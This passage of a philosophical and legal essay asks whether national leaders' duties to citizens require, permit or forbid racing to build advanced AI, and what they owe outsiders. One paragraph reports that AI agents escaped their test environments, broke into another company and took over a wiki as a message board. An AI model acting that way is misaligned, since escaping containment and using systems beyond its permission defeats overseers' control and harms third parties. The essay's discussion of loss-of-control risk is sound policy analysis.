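# What National Leaders Owe Citizens and Outsiders in the Race for Advanced AI

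## The choice facing a national leader

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and some fear that a rival will build the most capable systems first. Suppose intelligence officials tell a head of government that a rival state may soon build AI powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries. Developing AI faster at home would improve the odds of staying ahead, but it would also raise the odds of a disaster that would spread to other countries. The leader represents one country's citizens, while most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Nobody can say with much confidence how large either danger is.

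RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has staged an exercise very close to this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which participants advised an imaginary US president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed that threshold and asked for direct government support. Advisers who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. It is hard to tell how much of this was a disagreement about duty, because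 the two camps also disagreed about how dangerous the technology was, how long a first-mover advantage would last and how much time the president had.

Donald Trump faced a version of the question in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A day later, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). By the end of the month, he had also agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

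### Racing, superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It could follow AGI quickly, because AI systems already do much of the engineering for their successors, and each improvement could speed up the next. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

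An AI advantage is a lead over other states in the capability or use of advanced AI, together with the military, economic and political power it brings. It can range from a small lead to one large enough to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Racing means speeding up a country's development of advanced AI to get ahead of rivals, with some loss of safety. Restraint means giving up some speed or advantage for safety, either alone or on condition that rivals do the same.

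*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four beliefs that usually underlie a policy of racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that a state that controls it while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that the nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on which state gains that advantage, and that some other state is already racing or probably will. A leader who doubts any one of these has much less reason to race.

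Unlike earlier arms races, this contest could end in loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop powerful AI systems. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for it: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely it is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

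In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to pose this danger. Events the following summer cast some doubt on that judgement. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, as Parrack (2026) recounts in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, meaning conduct contrary to their developers' intentions. These failures were serious, but they were not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could still pause its training runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that researchers have evidence of particular abilities that could contribute to loss of control, but no evidence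 that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why speed would make things worse. A race leaves less time to work out how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and it draws money and staff away from that work. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the competing states to study safety together. As in older arms races, the country might also lose anyway, or the contest might end in war.

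Advocates of racing dispute the link between speed and danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI reportedly found readers in Washington, argued that a healthy lead makes a country safer because it can use part of that lead to proceed cautiously at the critical moment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing but set out a related technical argument for it, that researchers may only learn to control powerful systems by studying them. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lot to go right. China would have to refrain from preventive war, and the winner would have to want to use its lead for safety. The second condition depends on the character of a government, so a leader who relies on it is also making a promise on behalf of successors.

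### What a leader can do

In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI, so a president influences the race mostly from outside, through money, rules and diplomacy. Nearly all of these tools can be used either to speed up the race or to slow it down.

Government funding can speed up AI development or make it safer. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. A government could put the same money into safety research. Regulation can also speed up development or slow it down. The advisers in the RAND exercise often wanted to relax energy rules and give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A government that wanted to slow down could instead cap the computing power that companies use for research while letting them keep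 selling their existing AI, which is roughly what Parrack means by "pacing".

Export controls slow a rival by denying it advanced chips. But the United States has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the country has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Without secrecy, there may be little lead to protect, since a rival that steals a finished model or the methods behind it can catch up overnight. But secrecy also keeps safety discoveries from the people who need them. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side gained if the other lost control of its arsenal.

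Treaties are the most obvious tool for restraint. Proposals range from joint safety research to an international agency or a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems. All but the mildest raise the problem of checking that the other side complies. The other side must also sign, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to hold China back in order to encourage a deal in which both sides slow down.

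A leader can also adopt a policy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes such a policy, under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt, prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces and keep its options open, however the technology develops.

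### Three possible answers

Role morality is the set of duties and permissions that come with an office or profession, which may differ from those of a private person. A defence lawyer, for example, may work to free a client whom other people should not help. A head of government faces the question of how far the office changes what they may do, and to whom.

The duty most often attached to political office is a fiduciary mandate, which requires leaders to use their entrusted power for the citizens and not for their own ends. A leader is like a trustee who manages a fund for a family. The trustee may not spend the fund on their own holiday, but this duty alone does not determine what the trustee may do to the neighbours for the family's benefit.

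In this case the neighbours are outsiders, people who are affected by a state's decision but are not its citizens and have no vote on it. Most of humanity are outsiders to any country that might lead in AI.

On one view, a national leader's office requires seeking the greatest AI advantage available, so holding back betrays the people who entrusted the leader with power. On another, the office permits racing, even at some risk to the whole world. On a third, it allows or even requires a leader to give up some advantage for international safety.

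Some of these three answers can be true together. An act is required only when leaving it undone is forbidden, so "a leader must race" rules out "a leader may hold back". "A leader may race" does not rule it out, because racing and restraint could both be permitted, just as someone facing a mugger may either fight or hand over the wallet. Citizens would then judge the leader's choice as they judge most policy, by whether it was wise. The third answer covers two different positions, since a leader may still be free to race if the office merely allows restraint, but racing is wrong if the office requires restraint.

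The distinction between permission and duty matters because people who argue for racing often confuse the two. They show that national survival can justify a terrible risk, then conclude that a leader who declines the risk has failed the nation. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that a mandate obliges its holder to secure every advantage the holder may lawfully secure. The premise might be true, but the appeal to survival alone does not establish it. Critics of racing can make the reverse mistake by showing that a leader may give up part of a lead and concluding that the leader must do so.

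The answer may also depend on the level of danger. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the reason to reduce suffering, and reasons that belong to a particular person because of a role, relationship or commitment, such as a president's reason to protect Americans. Cibralic holds that leaders have both kinds and that no formula removes the tension between them. In Cibralic's account, catastrophic and irreversible risk limits which strategies a leader may consider at all, rather than being one more factor to weigh, and the leader may favour citizens only within that limit. On such a view, a president might be free to spend heavily on data centres but have no right to waive safety tests.

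### Three questions that people run together

Public argument about AI races tends to mix up what serves citizens, what leaders are permitted to do to outsiders, and what is feasible. A leader needs to answer all three questions, and good evidence on one can be nearly useless for answering another.

What serves citizens is largely a question of fact and prudence. Citizens gain from a lead in AI, but they would also die in a global disaster, so even a leader who cared only about them would have to weigh both. Parrack assumes that slowing down would be safer and asks only whether the United States is in a position to do it. By Parrack's estimate, the country has about nine times China's computing power for AI but only a few months' lead in research. On those numbers, it could slow its research, keep its main advantage, computing power, and use the time to secure its laboratories against spies.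 An American president could accept this argument and still not know what the country owes to anyone else. A leader whose country lacked such a surplus of computing power could not use the argument.

What leaders may do to outsiders is a moral and legal question that the national interest alone can't settle. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If racing added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that killed everyone, the expected toll would be roughly 3.4 million Americans and nearly 80 million others. A leader who counted only citizens would leave out those 80 million. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the case for racing as a claim about national self-interest. They add that, if morality counts everyone's interests, showing that a country *morally* ought to race would require showing that its victory would be much better for the world.

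Feasibility depends on what other states will do and what anyone can verify. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes any American slowdown conditional on China's restraint in return. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

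A common reply to calls for restraint is that the rival will build advanced AI anyway. If this is true, it weakens the case for slowing down alone, since outsiders would face much the same danger from the rival's systems. But it is not a reason to refuse a mutual agreement that the rival would keep. Outsiders could also still have a claim on the leader, though restraint by one country may be a poor way of honouring it.

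These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Philosophers and lawyers can work out what a mandate implies and whether a duty follows from a permission, but they cannot measure the danger of a race. Modellers can show which choice serves a country once they have assumed what each outcome is worth. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, for example, starts from a game in which each side gains by defecting, although both would do better by cooperating. Past decisions about dangerous technologies are the best guide to what leaders are willing to give up, though the cases are few and none involved a technology that might outwit the people in charge of it. Experiments and surveys can measure what people will accept from a leader, which is evidence of what citizens have authorised but much weaker evidence of what outsiders are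 owed. The record of 2025 and 2026 can show which way leaders are leaning and what reasons they give in public, but not whether those reasons are good.

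## Philosophical argument: what a mandate from citizens requires

The simplest case for racing appeals to the leader's job. Donald Trump gave a well-known version of it on 1 June 2017, when announcing that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. "I was elected to represent the citizens of Pittsburgh, not Paris," Trump said, as Abramson reported in *President Trump Will Withdraw U.S. From Paris Agreement* (2017). The same thought, applied to AI, yields an argument that racing is compulsory:

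1. National leaders hold their power in trust for their citizens.
2. People who hold power in trust must put the beneficiaries first.
3. A greater AI advantage benefits the citizens.
4. So national leaders must seek the greatest AI advantage they can get.

The conclusion goes well beyond the premises, though the premises sound like things a decent leader would accept. Putting people first means ranking their interests above those of others, which does not require getting them as much as possible of one particular good. Parents can put their children first without maximising the children's income. The conclusion follows only if an AI advantage matters more to citizens than anything they would lose by pursuing it, and if holding office cancels any conflicting duty.

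Trump did not go that far in his speech. According to PolitiFact, he also said that the United States would begin negotiations to re-enter the accord or to reach "an entirely new transaction" on fair terms. He was objecting to the terms of one agreement, which a president can do without believing that the office forbids all concessions. Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, who had also been elected to represent the city's citizens, disagreed about what was good for them. He replied that Pittsburgh would follow the Paris Agreement for the sake of its people, its economy and its future.

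### Where a leader's duties come from

The first premise is that the office itself creates duties. Michael Hardimon's "Role Obligations" (1994) gives an influential account of how this works. He defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, with content fixed by the role's function and force that "flows from the role" (quoted in Simmons 2000, *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*). For example, bus drivers must stop for passengers because the function of their job is to carry them. Other people have no such duty, even if they own a bus.

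Hardimon and Simmons disagree about how people acquire these obligations. On what Hardimon calls the standard view, people acquire them by signing on, so it is doubtful whether roles that people are born into, such as sister or citizen, create any obligations. Hardimon thinks this view distorts morality, while Simmons thinks a more careful version of it is true. An elected president has clearly signed on by campaigning for the job and swearing an oath, so both philosophers can accept that a president has special duties to citizens.

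Under Hardimon's definition, whether the president has a duty to race depends on what the office is for. If its function is to make the nation as powerful as possible, the president has that duty. If its function is to keep citizens safe and free, the duty depends on whether racing does that. The definition does not specify which function the office has. According to the summary of "Role Obligations" on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Hardimon also rejected the idea that role obligations are comprehensive and transparent, meaning that they cover everything and are plain to see. The office of president is more than two centuries old, so it is unlikely to carry clear duties about superintelligence.

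One view of the state's function is that a state is like a club, "a discretionary association for the mutual advantage of its members". The phrase comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who rejects this view. *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy* (Arvan 2009) sets out Buchanan's reasoning. If the state is such an association, it must aim only at its own citizens' interests. But morality sometimes requires states to intervene abroad for the sake of foreigners, for example to stop a genocide. Buchanan concludes that the theory is false.

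Arvan denies the first step. John Locke and John Rawls, the two philosophers whom Buchanan discusses as defenders of the view, both thought that a state could exist for its members' benefit and still have duties to everyone else. In Locke's theory, people have a duty to protect the natural rights of all humankind, and they keep it when they found a government. Arvan seems right. The members of a sailing club run it for themselves, but they still may not ram other people's boats. So a leader can accept the club view, and with it the first premise, without accepting that the office requires racing however much that harms others.

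Arvan also preserves the most plausible part of Trump's remark by distinguishing internal legitimacy, a state's ability to justify its power to its own members, from external legitimacy, its ability to justify that power to humanity. Citizens can demand more of their state than foreigners can, such as a fair share of the country's wealth, so a president who treated voters in Pittsburgh and Paris exactly alike would be neglecting the job.

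### What a trustee owes

The second premise draws on fiduciary law, which governs people who manage the affairs of others, such as trustees, guardians and company directors. Criddle and Fox-Decent, two legal scholars who apply this law to states, cite work that treats political representatives as fiduciaries "subject to a duty of loyalty". The comparison is loose, since citizens usually cannot sue a president over a bad foreign policy, but it is useful because courts have had to decide what trustees must do.

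The duty of loyalty bars leaders from governing for their own benefit or a third party's. A leader would break it by speeding up AI development to enrich a friendly company or to announce a triumph before an election, or by slowing it down to win a job at an international organisation. Loyalty determines whose interests a leader must serve but gives little guidance on which policy serves them.

The duty of care covers how trustees reach a decision. They must investigate, take advice where they need it and show the caution of a prudent person. Courts judge them on what they knew and did at the time, so a lucky result does not excuse a careless choice. A leader would fail this test by racing without asking how likely loss of control was, or by slowing down without finding out how far the rival had got.

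The duty of candour requires fiduciaries to tell beneficiaries what they need to know to protect their interests. This duty is hard to reconcile with the secrecy that an AI race encourages. A leader can reasonably hide a system's design from foreign spies. It is much harder to justify hiding from citizens that the government's own experts think the project might kill them, because citizens cannot object to a danger they do not know about.

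Trustees also have discretion and are legally expected to use it. They may not simply take orders from someone else, and courts are slow to interfere with an honest decision that took account of the relevant facts. Two careful trustees can therefore make different choices without either breaking the trust. Compulsory racing leaves a leader much less discretion, because it settles in advance that the right choice is always more AI advantage.

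The best legal support for maximising comes from *Cowan v Scargill*, an English case of 1984. Trustees appointed by the miners' union wanted their pension scheme to stop investing overseas and in industries that competed with coal. The judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He held that trustees must seek the best return for the members, judged in relation to the risks, and set aside their own political views. He added that trustees might have to behave dishonourably, though not illegally, for instance by backing out of a handshake deal when someone else offers more. A supporter of compulsory racing could argue that a president's concern for the rest of the world, like the union's concern for coal, may be admirable but should not guide decisions made on other people's behalf.

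However, Megarry's rule weighs return against risk, and it applied to a fund whose single purpose was to pay pensions. He accepted that "benefit" could mean something other than money. For example, if all the members were adults who strongly disapproved of alcohol and tobacco, they might not benefit from a larger pension that came from selling those products. States have many purposes, and their citizens disagree about how to rank them, so the rule is a poor guide for national leaders.

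### The pension trustee's gamble

Suppose a trustee manages a fund that can already pay 10,000 people a decent pension. A bank offers an investment with a 99 per cent chance of doubling the fund within a year and a 1 per cent chance of wiping it out. The bank's investment would grow the fund to 1.98 times its present size on average, while ordinary investments might grow it to 1.05 times.

A trustee whose only duty was to maximise the expected amount of money would have to accept. If the bank repeated the offer every year, the trustee would have to accept it every time. The chance that the members had nothing would be 26 per cent after 30 years and about 95 per cent after 300.

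Nearly everyone would call this trustee reckless. The main American law on private pensions, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, requires trustees to spread investments to minimise the risk of large losses, unless it is clearly prudent not to. This is because money matters less to people the more of it they have. Members would spend a second pension on better holidays, but they would be unable to pay the rent if they lost the first.

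The trustee needs to know how likely ruin is and how much doubled pensions would improve the members' lives. Measured by how well those lives go, let the present pensions be worth 1, ruin 0, and doubled pensions 1 + *g*. If *p* is the chance of ruin, the members do better on average by gambling only when (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1, or equivalently when *p* is less than *g*/(1 + *g*). If doubled pensions made their lives 50 per cent better, the members could accept any chance of ruin below 33 per cent. If doubled pensions made their lives 1 per cent better, a 1 per cent chance of ruin would be slightly too high.

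A leader in an AI race has to estimate *g*, which the second premise does not supply, by asking how much better citizens' lives would be with a large lead than with a small one or none. *g* might be large enough to favour racing if a lead brought cures for common diseases that would otherwise take decades to find. But a leader who reasons this way is weighing one good against another, which a duty to maximise AI advantage would forbid.

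The comparison is unfair to racing in one respect, because a trustee who turns down the bank's offer keeps a safe fund, while a leader who decides not to race may leave citizens vulnerable to a rival. So suppose the fund is instead invested in a company that has a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed by a competitor this year. Now the bank's offer is safer as well as more profitable, and a prudent trustee should probably take it. In this form, which is its strongest, the argument from the mandate obliges a leader to take whichever course is estimated to be safer for citizens, whether that is racing or restraint.

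In another respect, the comparison makes racing look more acceptable than it is. Many countries have insurance schemes that pay at least part of a pension when a fund collapses, but nobody can insure a country against losing control of superintelligence. A leader's limit on the acceptable chance of ruin should therefore be lower than the trustee's.

### Whose interests, and which ones

Even a unanimous vote by adult citizens to take the gamble would not be the consent of everyone the leader serves, because a nation always includes children and normally expects future citizens. English trust law has a rule for a similar situation. If all the beneficiaries of a trust are adults and agree, they can end it and do what they like with the money. If some are children or not yet born, a court must also consent on their behalf.

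Trustees must also treat current and future pensioners even-handedly. In an AI race, today's voters may enjoy the economic growth while the young, who have more years to lose, bear more of the danger. But even-handedness can also favour moving faster, because an elderly or sick citizen may not live long enough to receive a medicine that slower progress would delay.

Leaders also serve the people who voted against them, which raises a different problem. Guardianship law has two standards for deciding on someone else's behalf. Under substituted judgment, a guardian does what the person in their care would have chosen. Under the best-interests test, the guardian does what is good for that person. Frolik (2008), in *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?*, asks whether substituted judgment is really the same as agency, and whether the best-interests test amounts to asking what a reasonable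 person would do. Arvan explains that Buchanan similarly distinguishes two versions of the club view. In one, the state pursues its citizens' best interests, and in the other it carries out their democratically expressed will.

Neither approach gives a leader a simple instruction to race. Surveys can help establish what citizens want, but if 55 per cent want to race, a leader using substituted judgment has no reason to think the other 45 per cent would choose the same, and babies have no past opinions to consult. The best-interests test covers everyone, but to apply it, the leader must again answer the trustee's question of how much a bigger lead would improve people's lives.

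Those lives depend on much more than national power, so a leader who considers only power leaves out most of what citizens entrusted to the office. Citizens need safety, work, privacy and a government they can remove. Some kinds of AI advantage could threaten these things, since a government with AI strong enough to dominate its rivals might also use it to dominate its own people. Citizens may also care about what their country does in their name, as Megarry's imagined pensioners cared about tobacco.

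### Whether an office can permit what is otherwise wrong

Even if racing would benefit citizens, it might still wrong other people. The argument then needs its other missing premise, that holding office cancels any duties that would forbid racing. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) argues that roles and institutions ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" of this kind.

Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and manipulates for personal gain. In Roland, everyone appoints a trustee to cheat and manipulate on their behalf. The victims suffer the same harms in both, but the people of Roland think they are virtuous because they are doing their duty to a client. The problem of hired hands, as Applbaum calls it, is how a professional can be obliged to do for a client what would be wrong to do for themselves. A promise to the client is not enough to create that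 obligation, since a contract killer has also made one.

According to the delegation argument, citizens can give a leader only the rights they have themselves. No citizen has the right to expose strangers to a serious risk of death for personal advantage. Citizens therefore cannot give a leader that right, however many vote for it, because people who each lack a right do not have it jointly.

One reply is that citizens have more rights than the argument suggests. They may defend themselves, and they may drive cars even though driving puts strangers at some risk. A leader who races to prevent conquest could be exercising the citizens' own right of self-defence. This is a good reply, but it supports only as much racing as defence needs, so it would not cover an already secure country that wanted to dominate. How much risk even a defender may impose depends on what states owe outsiders.

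Another reply disputes the first step, because institutions do seem to create new permissions. The Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, gives the example of a conservator, who manages the affairs of someone who cannot do so. Spending another person's money is normally theft, but a conservator may do it. Governments likewise tax and imprison people, which private citizens may not do. So a role can permit what would otherwise be wrong. But conservators receive power over the ward's money for the ward's benefit, and this gives them no power over the neighbours' money. A leader would need that kind of power over outsiders to gamble with the lives of foreigners.

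Applbaum finds the argument from fair play the most promising. People who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should accept its burdens, so they may have no complaint when other participants use tactics that its rules allow, just as poker players cannot object to bluffing. A government that is racing might have little ground to complain when its rival races too. But a country with no AI industry has not joined the race and may gain nothing from it, so the argument gives its people no reason to accept the danger.

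The remaining reply appeals to a division of moral labour. A defence lawyer can concentrate on the client because a prosecutor and a judge look after the other interests at stake. *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell 2025) compares three accounts of how this works. On the balancing model, a role adds reasons that people must weigh with all their others. On the shielding model, a role has its own moral code, and outside standards do not apply. Russell prefers the filtering model, on which a role removes some ordinary reasons from consideration and leaves the rest in force.

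Russell's main example is Linda Keen, who headed Canada's nuclear safety regulator in 2007. Inspectors found that a reactor at Chalk River lacked earthquake-safe emergency power for its cooling pumps. Keen kept it shut, although it made isotopes that hospitals around the world needed for scans and cancer treatment. She put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than international standards allowed. When ministers pressed her to consider the patients, she answered that the law gave the regulator authority only over safety and that Parliament was the right body to weigh safety against medical needs. Parliament did so and voted to restart the reactor.

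Russell thinks that Keen was right to leave the patients out of the decision, but the same reasoning may not allow a president to leave out foreigners. Keen's narrow focus was safe because Parliament could consider everything else, and Russell says that the case might look different if lawmakers had been unable to act. There is no world parliament to consider the interests that presidents ignore. The official who runs a national AI programme may be in Keen's position, but the head of government is closer to Parliament's, because he or she has to weigh the competing considerations.

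Leaders may still reply that a rival will build advanced AI anyway. Applbaum thinks this kind of claim may be true but justifies little. The claim that someone else will do the deed *more viciously* would justify a lot but, in Applbaum's view, usually fails in the professions. It might hold in an AI race if the rival were clearly more careless. A leader who relies on it needs evidence about the rival's safety practices, and evidence that racing would make the rival's system less dangerous or less likely to be built.

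### Buchanan's case against the exclusivity claim

The exclusivity claim is the view that leaders must, or may, base foreign policy on the national interest alone. If it were true, a leader would not need any of these replies. Buchanan examined it in "Beyond the National Interest" (2002) and again in *In the national interest* (2005), which gives two versions of it.

According to the Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis, foreign policy "always ought to be determined exclusively by the national interest". Buchanan counts war, trade, aid and attitudes to international law as foreign policy, so AI treaties and export controls would fall under it. The international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau wanted the national interest to be "the one guiding star, one standard thought, one rule of action". Buchanan softens this slightly by letting other considerations determine policy when the national interest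 is not at stake. If the greatest AI advantage is always in the national interest, then under the obligatory thesis leaders must race for it.

The weaker Permissible Exclusivity Thesis lets a state consider other values but never requires it to. Hunt (2014), in *The Global Ethics of Helping and Harming*, quotes Buchanan's statement of it, that a state "may subordinate all other values to the pursuit of the national interest". Buchanan concentrates on this version because whatever is obligatory must also be permissible, so refuting it would also refute the stronger claim that leaders must always follow the national interest alone.

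Parsons (2007), in *Review of "In the national interest" by Allen Buchanan*, points out that even the weaker thesis would allow a large military power to attack a weak and peaceful country purely for gain. Buchanan's central objection is that nobody can consistently accept the thesis and also believe in human rights. A right that any government may ignore whenever doing so is profitable gives its holder no protection.

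Buchanan considers two defences of the thesis. According to the first, fiduciary realism, leaders have an overriding duty to maximise the national interest, and they act in conditions like those Thomas Hobbes described for people without a government. No world sovereign enforces the peace, states are roughly equal in power, and each cares mainly about survival. In these conditions, the rational course is to dominate others before they dominate you, and moral rules do not apply.

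Buchanan answers the claim about leaders by observing that people who become someone's guardian, doctor or financial adviser keep the obligations they already had. Parents' duty to their children is one of the strongest anyone has, yet they may not kill another child to get a liver for their own. Buchanan answers the claim about the world by pointing out that states often cooperate, and that their aims change under pressure from citizens, companies and other governments. Fiduciary realism would also require a very rich country to put a small extra benefit for itself ahead of a great improvement in the lives of the world's poorest people.

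An AI race resembles Hobbes's state of nature in that there is no world sovereign and each side fears that the other will dominate it. But Hobbes assumed rough equality, and the United States and China are far more powerful than most of the countries they would put at risk. Trying to dominate first is rational only if it improves a state's chance of survival. If the attempt could end in losing control of the AI, even a leader who cared only about survival might still have reason to hold back.

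Proponents of the second defence, which Buchanan calls instrumental, accept that foreigners have human rights but argue that the world as a whole does best when each state pursues its own interest, much as competition between selfish firms can lower prices for everyone. Morgenthau added that states guided by morality will try to force their own values on others. Buchanan answers that human rights now have support across many cultures and can restrain states from doing this. National self-interest also doesn't reliably benefit everyone, since states often harm foreigners in pursuing it. The comparison with firms is especially weak for AI, because one state's failure could ruin other states too, while a company's bankruptcy does not usually ruin its competitors and customers.

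Hunt thinks Buchanan has chosen too easy a target. A leader could have a fiduciary duty in a world like Locke's, where basic moral duties bind states even without a world government. This would support a milder permissible thesis, that states may pursue only the national interest as long as they do not harm others in certain basic ways. Hunt suspects this is close to Buchanan's own position, since Buchanan agrees that each state should be mainly responsible for its own citizens. Hunt also argues that Buchanan never finds a principled limit to how much rich states must give to poor ones.

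Hunt's version of the exclusivity claim is the most defensible, and it does not require a president to race. It would let a president decline to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, but not harm them. Whether it would allow racing therefore depends on whether exposing people to a risk of catastrophe counts as harming them.

Buchanan takes seriously the complaint that leaders may sacrifice citizens for foreigners. In *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention*, he asks whether a war to protect people abroad can be legitimate from the standpoint of the citizens whose state fights it, when the war does not serve their own rights or interests. The complaint is usually weaker against restraint in AI, because a leader who slows down to prevent a global disaster is protecting citizens too. It is stronger when restraint is one-sided and a rival gains from it.

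### Leaders whom nobody elected

Trump's line begins "I was elected", but China, the other leading AI power, does not choose its leader in competitive elections. On one version of the fiduciary theory, an unelected leader's duties are no weaker, because they come from the power that any state has over people who cannot resist it. People under unelected rulers also have fewer ways to correct a mistake.

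The dispute between Hardimon and Simmons matters more here than for a president. A monarch who inherits the throne has not agreed to the role, so on the simplest version of the standard view, the role alone would impose no moral obligations. That is hard to believe if the monarch goes on to use the powers of the throne. A general who seizes power has chosen the role even more clearly, though without anyone's permission.

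Unelected leaders cannot say that citizens authorised the gamble, so they have to defend it entirely on the ground that it is good for citizens. Elected leaders can claim only slightly more authorisation, because voters choose between candidates on prices, immigration and much else, and cannot use their vote to say what chance of catastrophe they would accept.

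## Philosophical and legal argument: what leaders owe outsiders

Suppose an American company builds an AI that designs better medicines, and the government bans the company from selling those medicines abroad. People in Nigeria are no worse off than before, so their complaint, if they have one, is that the United States failed to help them. Now suppose the same company, hurrying to beat a Chinese rival, runs a system that has a small chance of escaping human control. The United States has then put people in Nigeria in danger. Most people think that endangering strangers needs a much stronger justification than failing to help them.

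Many defences of national self-interest justify only a failure to help outsiders. A president can argue that taxpayers' money belongs to the taxpayers to justify cutting foreign aid, but that argument doesn't justify letting a company risk foreigners' lives. Hunt's moderate version of the exclusivity claim has the same limit, since it still forbids harming others in basic ways.

Harming people can be hard to distinguish from not helping them, because harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A leader who says China would have built the same dangerous system anyway is claiming that outsiders are no worse off.

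### Why states may owe foreigners more

The philosopher Robert Goodin points out in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that, under the law, a state often owes more to foreigners than to its own citizens. In his examples, a government may dam a river at the expense of its own citizens downstream, but not at the expense of foreigners across the border. It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' health and property, but not those of people in the next country.

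Goodin's most useful example for AI concerns nuclear power. At the time, the Price-Anderson Act limited the liability of American reactor operators to $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and spread pollution to Canada, Americans would have been bound by that limit, but international law would not have recognised it for Canadians.

States have stronger duties to help their own citizens than to help foreigners. A state must protect its citizens when they are abroad and provide them with basic necessities, but without a treaty it has no such legal duties to foreigners. Its duties not to harm foreigners, however, are often stricter than its duties not to harm its own citizens.

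This is odd if shared nationality simply strengthens existing duties, because then poisoning a compatriot's air would be worse than poisoning a foreigner's. Goodin considers whether a country is instead a mutual-benefit society. Such a society may impose hardships, but only on its members and only if some good comes of them. The citizens who lose their river may get electricity from the dam, or at least benefit from the next public project, while the foreigners get nothing. Goodin thinks this explains the pattern but not who counts as a member. Many countries refuse citizenship to guest workers who have contributed for years. They also let severely disabled people remain citizens even if they will never contribute as much as they receive, and nearly everyone thinks this is right.

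Goodin himself sees special duties to compatriots as general duties that have been divided up. Everyone has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but hundreds of rescuers would get in each other's way, so it makes sense to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty exists only because everyone has a duty to the swimmer. Goodin thinks borders work similarly, by matching each person with a government responsible for protecting them.

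Goodin thinks that this arrangement lets states press their own citizens' claims strongly only if everyone else has a competent protector, just as lawyers may fight as hard as they can for their clients only if the other side has a lawyer too. Nigeria's government can speak for Nigerians in a trade dispute, though perhaps not very effectively, but it cannot shield them from an AI that nobody can stop. An American president who leaves Nigerians' safety from such an AI to their own government therefore leaves them without a competent protector.

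Goodin treats customary law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, which is questionable. Governments made that law, and they may have cared more about their territory than about people's health. But there is also a good moral reason for treating citizens and foreigners differently, since foreigners downstream, unlike citizens, cannot vote out the government that built the dam.

Goodin concludes that in the present world it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to give priority to compatriots. The case against endangering outsiders does not require so strong a claim. Many people think the bond between citizens matters for its own sake, and they can still accept that this bond gives nobody a right to send poison over the border.

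### Leaders as trustees for people abroad

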